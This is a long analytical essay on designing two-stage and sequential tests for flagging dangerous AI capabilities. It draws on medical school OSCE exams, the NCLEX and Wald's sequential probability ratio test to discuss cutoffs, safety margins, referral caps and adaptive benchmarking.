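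One such modification of ROC analysis charges M − k for missing an unfit student and k for wrongly referring a fit one. The charge for a miss is M − k because every referral costs k, including the correct ones, so catching an unfit student saves only M − k. This gives the same cut as minimising the loss, k/M, which is also the lower limit of the referral band when the second stage is perfect. With the costs used here, it equals 1%. Using M instead of M − k barely changes the cut when k is small, but charging a wrong referral the full cost of a wrong failure returns the cut to 9.1%.

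The Maastricht results probably overstate slightly how well the method would work for AI. The first day was part of the complete test, so the two were bound to agree to some extent, but a benchmark score isn't part of a laboratory trial with novices. A cut fitted to past cases also tends to do slightly worse on new ones.

Medical schools often add a multiple of the standard error of measurement to the pass mark. This error is the typical amount by which a student's score would vary between repeats of an equivalent examination. In *Advancing the OSCE*, Pell, Fuller and colleagues (2013) describe how Leeds chose its cut for a clinical examination in which students perform a task at each of several stations. Leeds had added one standard error to the pass mark in the old examination. For the first part of the new one it added two, about four percentage points, and expected this to remove almost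 all misses and to catch nearly everyone who would fail a separate requirement to pass 60% of stations. From the examination's reliability and earlier results, Leeds forecast that 8–16% of students would need the second part, and the first year's figure was within that range.

If errors follow a bell curve, a student whose true ability is exactly at the pass mark has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above it, compared with 16% for one standard error. The rule needs only a reliable estimate of the error, not data on past failures or costs. It is unclear how much the multiple matters. In *Sequential testing in a high stakes OSCE*, Currie, Sivasubramaniam and Cleland (2016) simulated shorter screening tests from the results of 388 students in Aberdeen and found similar sensitivity and specificity with one, two or three standard errors. This is surprising, because raising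 the mark on a given set of stations can only increase the number of students referred. The finding therefore seems a poor reason to choose the smallest margin.

The choice of stations matters as well as the cut. *Sequential Objective Structured Clinical Examination based on item response theory in Iran* compares twelve possible screening tests. The best two combined a strict cut with the stations that most sharply separated strong students from weak ones. Neither test passed anyone who failed the main examination, and both saved over 30% of the cost. Homer and colleagues add that wrong decisions become more common as the pass mark approaches the average score, because more students then score close to the pass mark. A developer whose models mostly score near the first-stage cut should likewise expect more wrong decisions.

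Finally, a tester can *cap referrals* at the capacity of the second stage. With 30 places, referring the highest scorers misses as many dangerous models as having no second stage, although it produces far fewer false alarms. If immediate restriction is possible, the places are better used on other models, because the developer can restrict the highest scorers without confirmation. Confirmation is most valuable near 9.1%, where clearing and restricting are equally bad. A cap therefore works like a higher k. In the example, the best band for 30 places runs from about 5% to 34%, and the expected loss falls from 291 to 257.

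That is still 56 more than with unlimited places, even after including the cost of 41 for the 41 extra assessments they would require. The developer should therefore expand the second stage if it can. Otherwise, a cap chosen for budgetary reasons can be mistaken for a judgment about safety.

### Why the numbers are hard to get for AI

Measuring a trigger's sensitivity requires models already known to be dangerous, and developers have few of them. If a trigger catches all of 10 such models, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Showing that sensitivity is at least 95% would take 59 dangerous models with no misses, and showing at least 99% would take 299. The test models would also have to resemble future models. No developer has anything comparable to Maastricht's several years of students sitting much the same examination.

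The standard error of measurement is easier to calculate, but it accounts only for luck with the questions, not for weak elicitation. On a benchmark of 200 independent questions, a model that answers half correctly has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the two-error rule would lower the cut by 7 points. Weak elicitation could hold the score down by much more than that every time the developer runs the test.

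The cut therefore needs a *safety margin*, a deliberate gap between it and the capability threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, provide a model from which one can work out its size. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and take the result of an evaluation to be the highest level that any test detects, which is a lower bound on the model's true level. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate r per unit of the scale, the chance of failing to notice that a model at level y has passed level c is

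exp(−r(y − c))

If the cut is exactly at the capability threshold, y − c is close to zero for a model that has just crossed the threshold, so the tests will almost certainly miss that model. To catch it 95% of the time, the developer has to put the cut 3/r below the threshold. Doubling the tests' detection rate, r, halves both this margin and the range of harmless models referred for confirmatory assessment. But r isn't known either, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of test results will usually be hard to quantify.

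People also disagree about M, the harm from a miss. When M is large, the lower limit is almost inversely proportional to it, so a tenfold disagreement about M leads to a roughly tenfold disagreement about the cut. The Burkina Faso study shows how far such judgments can move a threshold even for a familiar disease. When the researchers counted only deaths from malaria and from its treatment, treating adults was worthwhile if the probability of malaria was above 7.1%. When they included financial costs, the threshold rose to 52.5%, even with the higher of their two values for preventing a death. For children, the threshold was 1.1% or 5.4%, depending on which of the two values they used. The harm from a catastrophe involving a biological weapon is much harder to value than deaths from malaria or its treatment.

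Another step is converting scores into probabilities. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, the experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create malware with help from an AI model if that task were the hardest the model could solve. The group's chance without AI was 25%. The experts raised it to 30–35% for the models of the time, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

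Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded two people's answers because they had misunderstood the questions. The rest still disagreed widely. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to risk models with tens of quantities, each of which experts must estimate at five capability levels. These estimates concern the harm that follows from a given ability, so they are more useful for setting M than p. To set p, the developer still has to judge how likely a model with a certain benchmark score is to have the dangerous capability.

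Disagreement about p need not prevent a single decision, because the three expected losses are linear in p and so only its average matters. Suppose five equally credible experts put the probability that a model is dangerous at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10%. Three of the five are below the 1.6% limit, but the average is 2.7%, so the developer should refer the model. The developer would clear it if it went by the majority or by the median of 1%.

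### The argument from prerequisite tasks

Developers can avoid some of this estimation by showing that a model lacks an easier skill that the dangerous capability requires. In METR's template, failure on a task can provide strong evidence of this kind if the task is a prerequisite, so that a model that can't do it very likely lacks the dangerous capability. The model must also be *robustly* unable to do the task, even after the kind of effort a malicious actor with full access might make, such as further training on harmful tasks or connecting the model to tools.

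METR's template proposes that developers publish "early warning thresholds", scores below which they are confident that a model has not reached the capability threshold. Developers would also publish their best estimate of what a model at the capability threshold would score, so outsiders could inspect the safety margin between the two scores.

How confident a developer must be in the argument still depends on the costs. Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous and 70% of harmless ones fail the prerequisite task. With M at 100, a developer can safely clear the models that fail if fewer than about 21% of dangerous models would fail. With M at 1,000, the limit is 2%. A developer at the frontier might see a 50% chance that its next model is dangerous, which would lower the limit to about 1% even with M at 100. The argument is therefore strongest for developers well behind the frontier.

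A dangerous model could fail a first-stage task that isn't necessary for causing harm. For example, a model that can't troubleshoot laboratory protocols might still help someone who already has that skill but lacks another. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out ways to argue that an AI system is safe, includes the condition that the task designers are about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the system and its users. A strategy the designers missed may require different skills.

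Some tasks predict the capability without being part of it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which applies the argument to cyberattacks, accepts tasks that either resemble the necessary steps of an attack or otherwise strongly predict success. Prediction alone is the weaker ground, because a correlation among past models may no longer hold when developers change their training methods. Cybench results give some support for ordering tasks by difficulty, since models rarely solve a hard task without solving easier ones. But in one evaluation that Murray and colleagues cite, models reliably solved as few as 11 of the 14 tasks that had taken human teams up to 32 minutes, yet models also solved a few harder tasks. A single failure on an easy task therefore does not rule out success on a harder one.

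Using several tasks can raise or lower the chance of missing a dangerous model, depending on how the developer combines the results. The cyberattack template treats its two sets of tasks as adequate if failure on either would rule out the danger. If a dangerous model had a 5% chance of failing each set, independently, it would have almost a 10% chance of failing at least one and being cleared. Under METR's trigger, a model has to score low on every benchmark to avoid further assessment. With two benchmarks and the same independent 5% chance of a low score on each, the chance of a miss would be 0.25%, but there would be more false alarms. Weak elicitation on both benchmarks would raise the chance of a miss, possibly to as much as 5%.

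The requirement of robust failure suits a trigger especially poorly, because meeting it in full involves training the model on harmful tasks and building tools for it. That is most of the work of a confirmatory assessment, so the first stage no longer takes little effort. METR instead sets low benchmark cuts, using a safety margin in place of thorough elicitation. This is sound only if better elicitation would not raise the score by more than the margin.

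A model can also gain abilities after the test. *Safety Cases* requires that it remain unable to do the tasks throughout deployment, even as it learns or its developer modifies it, so a clearance needs an expiry date. Tasks also become obsolete. Passing a prerequisite task proves very little, so once most new models can pass it, the developer must either refer them all for confirmatory assessment or find a harder task. Harder tasks are closer to the dangerous capability, so they leave a smaller safety margin and usually make the test more expensive. Eventually, the only tasks that models still fail may be those in the confirmatory assessment.

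## Two-part clinical examinations

Several medical schools have used two-stage assessment for real pass-or-fail decisions. They test practical skill with an *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE), in which students move round a circuit of stations, spending 5 to 15 minutes at each on tasks such as examining a patient or explaining a treatment. The patients are real or played by trained actors, and an examiner marks each performance with a checklist, an overall scale or both. Marks depend partly on luck, because a student who is strong in cardiology may get mostly dermatology stations. Adding stations reduces the effect of luck. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review covering German-speaking countries, reports that more than ten stations can be enough for good reliability.

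Stations also require many examiners. Leeds needed up to 500 trained examiners over two days for about 260 students. The two-part form needs fewer because it recalls only the weaker students after a shorter screening part.

Leeds had reasons besides saving money for adopting the two-part format. Pell and colleagues point out that some students who narrowly fail an examination would have passed on another day, and some who narrowly pass would have failed. A conventional resit re-examines only the first group, so it can correct false alarms but not misses. Leeds had also found that most students with borderline or failing marks slipped further behind their classmates over the next two years, despite extra teaching. It therefore abolished the quick resit, and students who fail the full sequence now repeat the year. Leeds also raised the pass mark on the screening part, so some students who would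 previously have narrowly passed must now take the second part.

### The results at Leeds

In the 2011 pilot, 228 final-year students sat 16 stations. The school excused the 197 who scored at least two standard errors above the pass mark, and recalled the other 31 for nine more stations. Sixteen of the recalled students had reached the old mark, which was one standard error lower, and would probably have passed a single examination. One of them failed on the full 25 stations. The other 15 would probably have failed a single examination, but nine of them passed on the full 25. Those nine could start work as doctors on time, whereas waiting for a resit could have cost them up to a year's salary.

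Homer and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2016. By then, the fourth-year exam had 16 stations in its first part and 10 in its second, and the final-year exam had 13 and 12.

| Score on the first part | 2011, final year | 2016, fourth year | 2016, final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less than one standard error above the pass mark** | 6 of 15 failed | 12 of 21 failed | 1 of 7 failed |
| **Between one and two standard errors above** | 1 of 16 failed | 2 of 27 failed | 0 of 21 failed |
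| **Higher scores (excused from the second part)** | 197 students | 208 students | 235 students |

In total, the school recalled 107 of 747 students (14%) and failed 22 of them. The second part overturned 24 probable failures but only three probable passes, so it mainly corrected false alarms. To find those three, the school had to give 64 students extra stations that they would not have taken under a single examination.

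Even the three cases are uncertain, because the two fourth-year students might also have failed the old examination. Both failed because they had passed too few individual stations across the full sequence. Homer and colleagues sorted students by their total score on the first part, but the old examination also required a pass at 60% of stations. For the final year, they estimate that there is a student of this kind about once every two years.

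Some of the 24 overturned failures may also have been correct. A longer examination measures ability better, but a weak student can still get lucky on the second day. Neither Leeds study compares the results with the students' later performance as doctors, so "false alarm" here means only that a student failed the shorter examination but passed the longer one.

### Reliability and cost

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from real differences between students rather than luck. In the pilot, it was 0.709 for the first 16 stations, slightly below the forecast of 0.739. For all 25 stations, Pell and colleagues report 0.792, compared with a forecast of 0.806.

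The figure for 25 stations is a calculation. Only the weakest students sat both parts, and reliability within such a narrow group would not be comparable with reliability across the whole year. Pell and colleagues therefore used the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts what happens to a reliability *r* when an examination becomes *n* times as long with stations of the same kind:

New reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

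With r = 0.709 and n = 25/16, this gives 0.792. The result is reasonable if the extra stations are as good as the first 16, but the pilot provided no way to check that.

Leeds planned to move in steps to 12 stations in each part. Given a typical reliability of 0.75 for the old 18-station examination, the formula predicts 0.67 for the 12 stations that excused students sit and 0.80 for the 24 that recalled students sit. Under the same assumptions, the typical error in a student's average mark would be 22% larger with 12 stations than with 18, and 13% smaller with 24. The raised cut compensates for the larger error, because students must clear the pass mark by a wider margin before the school excuses them.

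Pell and colleagues estimated the cost of this 12-and-12 design, not the pilot, for 250 students. They assumed that 10 students would need a resit under the old system and 40 would need the second part under the new one. A student-station assessment is one student performing at one station.

| | Old examination and resit | Two-part examination |
|---|---|---|
| **First sitting** | 250 × 18 = 4,500 | 250 × 12 = 3,000 |
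| **Second sitting** | 10 × 18 = 180 | 40 × 12 = 480 |
| **Total student-station assessments** | 4,680 | 3,480 |
| **Estimated cost** | £124,000 | £95,300 |

The number of assessments falls by about a quarter. It would stay below the old total unless the school had to recall at least 140 of the 250 students. Giving all 250 the full 24 stations would require 6,000 assessments.

Hiring one fewer examination centre saves £16,400, more than half of the £28,700 total. The second part also needs its own centre, so it costs about £570 per student, compared with £290 for the first part. Once the school has opened that centre, recalling a few more students adds little to the cost, which is a reason not to make the referral band too narrow. The itemised costs leave out examiners' time, so the true saving is probably larger. University of Leeds' impact statement, *Improving the quality and efficiency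 of healthcare professional education and training*, puts the saving at around £90,000 a year, though it cites the same paper that gives the £28,700 figure.

### Misses among the excused students

According to Homer and colleagues, none of the 443 students excused from the second part in 2016 failed, because students who did well enough on the first part passed automatically. Some of them might have failed overall if they had sat both parts.

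The same gap affects an examination at Hull York Medical School. Cookson, Crossley and colleagues (2011) describe the school's 2009 finals in *A final clinical examination using a sequential design to improve cost-effectiveness*. Candidates saw four real patients and sat six OSCE stations, and about a third went on to another four patients and six stations. The design saved the school about £30,000. Cookson and colleagues judged it by how well the first part predicted the final result, and found the first part highly predictive. But the other two thirds of candidates took only the first part, so it determined their final result and the prediction could not have been wrong for them.

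If every student has sat the whole examination, researchers can treat some of the stations as a hypothetical screening test and count the misses, which are students the screening test would have excused but who failed the examination overall. The Maastricht simulation by Muijtjens used this method and found a miss rate of at most 0.2% with a 30–40% cut in testing time.

Even when only a small percentage of the students excused by a screen are unfit, they can be a large share of all the unfit students. In *Sequential Objective Structured Clinical Examination based on item response theory in Iran*, 13 of 266 students failed a ten-station examination. A hypothetical screen using four of the stations and an ordinary pass mark would have excused 251 students, 98% of whom passed the whole examination. The other 2% were five of the 13 students who failed, so the screen's sensitivity would have been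 only 62%. A stricter mark on the same four stations would have caught all 13, but it would have recalled 42 students instead of 15. Maastricht's 0.2% is also a share of the students excused, so it doesn't measure the screen's sensitivity.

Currie and colleagues used the Aberdeen simulations to study the length of the screen as well as its pass mark. They drew 5,000 random selections of 6 to 14 of the examination's 15 stations and applied each to random groups of 100 students. Specificity generally rose with the number of stations, while sensitivity varied between 84% and 98%. They suggested eight stations as a reasonable compromise, with a sensitivity of 88–89% and a specificity of 83–86%.

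The eight-station screen misses 11–12% of failing students if a "positive" is a failing student, and 14–17% if it is a passing student. Either rate would be high for a trigger meant to catch dangerous models. As at Maastricht, the comparison also favors the screen, because its eight stations make up more than half of the full examination.

Other simulations show how much of the saving a school gives up to avoid false passes. *Prediction accuracy and financial savings of four screening tests* (Petrusa, Hales and colleagues, 2000) used results from 434 students at four schools who had each seen 13 cases. One screen produced no false passes but saved only 27% of the cost. Another saved 62%, with 5% false passes. A third would have excused 67% of students, with 1% false passes. The absence of false passes with the first screen is weaker evidence than the sample of 434 suggests, because only the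 failing students could have produced one.

### Why Canada stopped

The largest live trial was the Medical Council of Canada's licensing examination in 1997. According to *Sequential Objective Structured Clinical Examination based on item response theory in Iran*, an analysis of earlier Canadian results had already found that ten stations chosen at random from the usual 20 could classify candidates accurately with a fairly strict cut-off score.

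*A Sequenced OSCE for Licensure* (Smee, Dauphinee and Blackmore, 2003) reports the results when the Council tried a sequenced examination on 1,796 candidates at 14 sites. The ten-station screen had a reliability of 0.66, close to what Leeds later predicted for its 12-station first part. The Council recalled 546 candidates, about 30%, and saved about $350,000 compared with the previous year, mainly on examiners and actors.

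It nevertheless gave up the format after one sitting. Homer and colleagues attribute this to tight timetables and the difficulty of running a two-part examination in such a large country. Smee and colleagues also trace most of the logistical problems to the number of sites, and add that many candidates and teachers disliked the format. Smee and colleagues considered the examination cost-effective and statistically acceptable, and thought that other institutions might learn most from its logistical and political problems.

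Only 1.7% of Canadian first-time candidates failed, the lowest rate since 1992. The candidates may have been unusually strong that year, or the screen may have excused some who would have failed on 20 stations. If 1% of the excused candidates would have failed, testing everyone on 20 stations would have raised the overall failure rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The Council could not tell whether this had happened because it had no second-part results for the excused candidates.

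The format has done better in Britain, where each medical school runs its own clinical examination and can arrange the second part locally. According to the University of Leeds, at least eight of the 33 British schools had adopted it or were doing so by 2020. Lim, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding students' self-efficacy and motivation in sequential OSCE*, report that at Sheffield, one of these schools, 636 students sat 12 stations and 22 of them had to sit another 12. About 0.5% of the cohort fail overall and repeat the year.

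Sheffield's recall rate of 3.5% is a quarter of the pooled rate at Leeds. One likely reason is that Sheffield recalls only students who both score less than two standard errors above the pass mark and pass fewer than eight stations. Requiring both conditions reduces the number of students who sit the second part, but makes it more likely that a weak student passes without sitting it.

The final mark is also easier to reach than the mark for being excused. Sheffield requires one standard error above the average pass mark of the two parts, and the standard error of 24 stations is about 30% smaller than that of 12. A student who scores one and a half standard errors above the pass mark on the first part can therefore be recalled, do equally well on the second, and pass comfortably.

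In 22 interviews, Lim and colleagues found that students who saw the second part as another opportunity were more confident, while those who saw it as a punishment described more anxiety and less motivation. Leeds also had to reassure recalled students that they had not failed.

### What carries over to AI

Underperformance has opposite effects in clinical examinations and capability testing. If a nervous student scores too low, the school recalls the student, and the second part can correct the false alarm. A model tested with poor prompts or without the right tools also scores too low, but the low score clears it, so no second stage follows to correct the miss. The 24 corrected failures at Leeds are therefore a poor guide to how often a confirmatory assessment would correct a developer's first-stage mistake.

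The second part of an examination also samples the same range of skills as the first. Leeds plans both parts to a single blueprint, which is why it can pool the marks and use the Spearman-Brown formula. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to give a model with a borderline score more questions of the same kind. Quadrupling the length of a benchmark would halve its standard error, so this would be an easy way to check whether the score was luck. It would not show whether a model that answers questions about laboratory work can help a novice do that work.

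Hull York's results give reason for caution about relying on one kind of task. Candidates' marks with real patients correlated only weakly with their marks at OSCE stations, although both are meant to reflect clinical skill. Noise could explain much of the weakness. In the first part of the examination, reliability was 0.63 for the four patients and 0.38 for the six stations, so the correlation could hardly have exceeded 0.5 even if both measured the same thing. The school used both kinds of task in its first part, so it did not need marks on one to predict marks on the other. A multiple-choice trigger does need to predict performance in a practical trial, and the examination studies do not show that it can.

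Small numbers are another obstacle. Among 747 students at Leeds, a single examination had only three probable misses, and a developer that tested ten models a year would need about 75 years to test 747. Even the schools, which have many more candidates, cannot count the misses among people excused from the second part unless some of them take it anyway.

The organisational lessons depend much less on the statistics and probably transfer best. Leeds schedules both parts before anyone sits the first. A developer who looks for biologists and laboratory space only after a high benchmark score may find that the confirmatory assessment can't finish before the planned release, and then has a strong incentive to shorten or skip it. Booking the second stage in advance removes some of that pressure, although the developer may pay for capacity it doesn't use.

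Developers also need to be able to admit that a model was referred. A referral means only that the first test was inconclusive, and at Leeds almost four in five recalled students later passed. If customers or investors treat a referred model as dangerous, its developer will be tempted to set the first-stage cutoff so high that few models reach it.

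## Tests that stop when the decision is clear enough

The two-part clinical examinations can stop early only after the first set of stations. A test can instead be designed to stop after any task, as soon as there is enough evidence to decide, so that very strong and very weak candidates finish quickly and only borderline ones take a long test.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gave the standard rule for when to stop. The tester begins with two hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every result. Suppose a capable model solves 70% of a benchmark's tasks and an incapable one solves 50%. A success is then 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one, and a failure is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as likely.

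If the tasks are independent, these ratios multiply. Testers usually add their logarithms instead, which comes to the same thing. Each success adds ln 1.4, or 0.336, to a running total that starts at zero, and each failure subtracts 0.511. The total is called the log likelihood ratio. Testing continues until it reaches one of two bounds:

Flag the model at ln((1 − β)/α)

Clear the model at ln(β/(1 − α))

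Here α and β are the false-alarm and miss rates the tester will accept. With both at 5%, the bounds are 2.94 and −2.94.

| Results so far | Running total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **9 successes, no failures** | 3.03 | Flag |
| **14 successes, 3 failures** | 3.18 | Flag |
| **10 successes, 10 failures** | −1.74 | Continue |
| **12 successes, 14 failures** | −3.11 | Clear |
| **No successes, 6 failures** | −3.06 | Clear |

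Six straight failures are enough to clear a model, but flagging one takes nine straight successes. A capable model fails fairly rarely, so a failure is stronger evidence than a success.

The upper bound limits false alarms because any results that reach it are at least 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one. Capable models are therefore flagged at least 19 times as often as incapable ones. They can't be flagged more than 100% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. This holds however often the tester checks the total. In practice, the last task usually carries the total a little past a bound, which tends to make errors slightly rarer than planned.

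By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of 32 tasks for a capable model and 30 for an incapable one. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 65. *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculated the saving for an idealised version in which evidence arrives continuously. The saving is 51% when both error rates are 5% and 58% when both are 1%, and it is always between 36% and 75% when the two rates are equal.

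### Unequal errors need unequal evidence

A trigger should miss less often than it gives false alarms, so suppose the developer sets β at 1% and α at 10%. The bounds move to 2.29 and −4.50, so seven straight successes now flag a model and nine straight failures clear one. The evidence needed to flag a model falls from 19:1 to about 10:1, while the evidence needed to clear one rises to 90:1.

This makes the test longer for most models. An incapable model now takes about 44 tasks on average instead of 30, while a capable one takes 27 instead of 32. By the formulas that Doerks and colleagues give, the test is on average 66% shorter than a fixed-length test for capable models but only 41% shorter for incapable ones. They also show that when both error rates are very small and very unequal, the saving for one of the two groups can almost disappear. A developer who wants a tiny miss rate and whose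 models are mostly harmless is in roughly that position.

The error rates apply only to the two hypotheses the tester chose. If a model solves 60% of the tasks, the total tends neither to rise nor to fall. With the 5% bounds, the test would take about 50 tasks on average, and the two decisions would be about equally likely. Some runs would be far longer, since Wald's rule has no maximum length. The tester has to choose the two percentages so that a wrong decision about a model between them is tolerable.

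### The nursing licence examination

Nurses in the United States take a test of this general kind, the NCLEX, to get a licence. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) owns the test. Its *2026 NCLEX® Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026) sets a minimum of 85 questions, a maximum of 150, and a time limit of five hours, including breaks.

After each answer, the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability from all the answers so far. It then picks a question that the candidate should have about a 50% chance of getting right, while keeping to fixed proportions of each subject. Because stronger candidates get harder questions, the percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of a candidate's ability. The computer needs each question's difficulty in advance, so NCSBN first tries new questions on a large sample of candidates without counting the answers.

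The examination can end in three ways:

- **The 95% rule.** Once the candidate has answered the minimum number of questions, the computer stops when it is 95% certain that the candidate's ability is above or below the passing standard. Most examinations end like this.
- **Maximum length.** If the computer is still unsure after the last question, it drops the 95% requirement. The candidate passes if the final estimate is at or above the standard, however narrowly.
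- **Running out of time.** A candidate who has not reached the minimum number of questions fails. Otherwise the final estimate decides.

A longer test would not necessarily settle the result for borderline candidates. The transcript of NCSBN's video *NCLEX Exam* (2013), from when the maximum was 250 questions, describes a candidate whose result was still uncertain after all 250.

Wald's bounds allow for repeated checking, but the 95% rule uses an ordinary interval, which is right 95% of the time only if the tester checks once. Checking after every question gives a candidate just below the standard dozens of chances to pass by luck. The minimum length reduces this problem by preventing decisions based on a lucky start.

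Retakes also add to the misses. NCSBN allows up to eight attempts a year, at least 45 days apart. If an unfit candidate had a 2.5% chance of passing each time and learned nothing in between, they would have an 18% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts. A developer can create the same problem in an afternoon by rerunning a trigger until the model clears it.

The NCLEX must give every candidate a pass or a fail, so it needs a rule for candidates whose results are still unclear when the test ends. When a trigger test leaves the result unclear, evaluators can do better by referring the model for confirmatory assessment.

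### Adaptive tests for language models

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models, mainly to save money. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, distinguishes choosing the next question based on earlier answers from deciding when to stop, although the NCLEX combines the two.

Most methods for choosing questions use item response theory, the statistical model behind many adaptive examinations. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

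1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If P is that probability, the information the question provides about θ is a²P(1 − P). This is greatest when P is 50%, which is why the NCLEX aims for questions that the candidate has an even chance of answering.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated a and b for six benchmarks from the published results of 102 language models. They then tested successive versions of six other models during training, choosing the question with the most information at each step. They checked the scores by using them to predict the models' ranks on a different benchmark of the same ability. With 10 questions per benchmark, the predicted ranks were wrong by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0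 for 10 random questions. With 500 questions, the average error was 8.3 places for chosen questions and 9.1 for random ones.

Those comparisons used a fixed number of questions. When Hofmann and colleagues instead stopped testing once the ability estimate was precise enough, one model needed about 20 questions early in training and over 80 midway through.

Four later studies compare shortened tests with full ones. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used results from more than 3,000 models and required at least 30 questions before stopping. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on questions from a confidential Chinese medical examination. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) covered six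 safety benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating questions once the score is precise or stable enough, rather than selecting them by difficulty.

| Study | Full test | Amount used | Agreement with the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
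| **Li and colleagues** | HellaSwag, 5,600 questions | 41 questions | Accuracy wrong by 2.0 percentage points on average |
| **Zheng and colleagues** | Medical examination, 2,815 questions | 37 questions | Correlation of 0.988 |
| **Spagliardi and colleagues** | WMDP-Bio, 1,273 questions | 78 questions | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
| **Pilditch** | About 200 questions, each asked 10 times | 3–43% of the trials | Score wrong by 0.6 percentage points on average |

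These savings are real, but much of the saving comes from the full tests being longer than necessary. On HellaSwag, 100 random questions gave an average error of 2.4 percentage points, hardly worse than the 41 chosen ones. On WMDP-Bio, 78 random questions gave a rank correlation of 0.86. On SafetyBench, choosing questions adaptively did worse than choosing them at random, with a correlation of only 0.82 compared with 0.97 for about 3,000 questions each. Pilditch's largest savings are relative to asking every question ten times, which few developers would do for an overnight benchmark.

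None of the four studies measures how often the short test puts a model on the wrong side of a cutoff, which is the most important thing to know about a trigger. A short test can rank models well and still misclassify those near the cutoff. It can also waste effort by measuring more precisely than the decision requires. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 1,500 independent tasks, while Wald's test separates 50% from 70% in about 30.

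### Where the assumptions fail

*Dependent tasks* make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a benchmark contains groups of three near-identical tasks, and a model either solves or fails all three. Six straight failures are then only two independent failures. A capable model would have a 9% chance of failing the first two groups and being cleared at once, although the developer set the miss rate at 5%. If all six tasks were independent, the chance would be 0.07%. The simplest remedy is to count each group as one task.

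Zheng and colleagues checked their questions for this kind of dependence and found very little, but they used answers from human students. A model's answers to two questions may be closely related even when students' answers are not, if the model was trained on a web page that covers both.

*Uneven difficulty* matters most when the tasks come in a fixed order. If a benchmark begins with its hardest tasks and a capable model solves only 40% of them, the running total will fall by about 0.17 per task. The test will typically clear the model after about 17 tasks, before it reaches the ones the model is good at. Drawing tasks at random avoids this, and Pilditch makes random order a condition for using the software. Item response theory accounts for difficulty directly, but only if the difficulty estimates are right for the model being tested.

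Those estimates go out of date as models improve. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no earlier model could answer all receive the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches those questions, and the test can't rank them by difficulty. Li and colleagues measured a milder form of the problem on ARC, a benchmark of science questions. They estimated the difficulties from models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. At their strictest precision setting, the average error in accuracy was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 when old and new models were mixed.

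In the medical test, the hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, but the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, had an ability of 2.25. No question was hard enough to be informative about o1, so the test needed 73 questions to measure it, compared with only 23 for some much weaker models. An adaptive trigger is therefore least efficient for the models most likely to be dangerous. Since o1 is now an old model, current ones would probably exceed the hardest question's difficulty by even more.

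Most of the saving disappears when successes are rare. For some dangerous tasks, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may already be a concern. If a capable model succeeds 1% of the time and an incapable one 0.1%, Wald's test with β at 1% and α at 10% would need 498 failures in a row to clear a model. Pilditch's software allows for this by treating uncertainty as five times larger when the success rate is below 1%, so it stops later. The nine main trials did not test that safeguard, because even the weakest model scored about 5%.

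### Early stopping as a first stage

Early stopping suits a trigger best when each task is expensive. A few hundred multiple-choice questions cost little and can all run at once, while an adaptive test has to wait for each answer or batch of answers before continuing. Pilditch notes that a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in some benchmarks where models work with tools over many steps, so stopping after 30 tasks instead of 65 saves a substantial amount. However, developers have much less data on the difficulty of these tasks, and Spagliardi and colleagues had not yet tried their method on them. Wald's test with randomly drawn tasks is probably the better choice for these benchmarks, since it doesn't need an estimate of each task's difficulty.

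The developer should also set a maximum length and refer any model whose result is still undecided at that point. This produces more false alarms but can't produce more misses, because it only adds referrals for models that a longer test might have cleared. The developer should do the same when a time limit or technical fault ends the test before a decision, just as the NCLEX fails candidates who run out of time before reaching the minimum length.

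Stopping early to refer a model is much safer than stopping early to clear it, because a referred model will be tested again. A cautious developer could therefore stop as soon as a model does well, but require the whole benchmark before clearing one. If most models were harmless, this rule would lose most of the saving from stopping early, because most models would have to complete the whole benchmark. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much the tasks cost to run and how confident the developer is that they are independent.

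Even a perfectly run sequential test controls only the risk of misjudging how many tasks of a given kind a model can solve. Suppose a capable model would solve 70% of the tasks with proper tools but solves only 50% with the developer's tools. With the 5% bounds, the test will clear it about 95% of the time. Adding tasks and tightening the bounds would make that wrong decision more likely.

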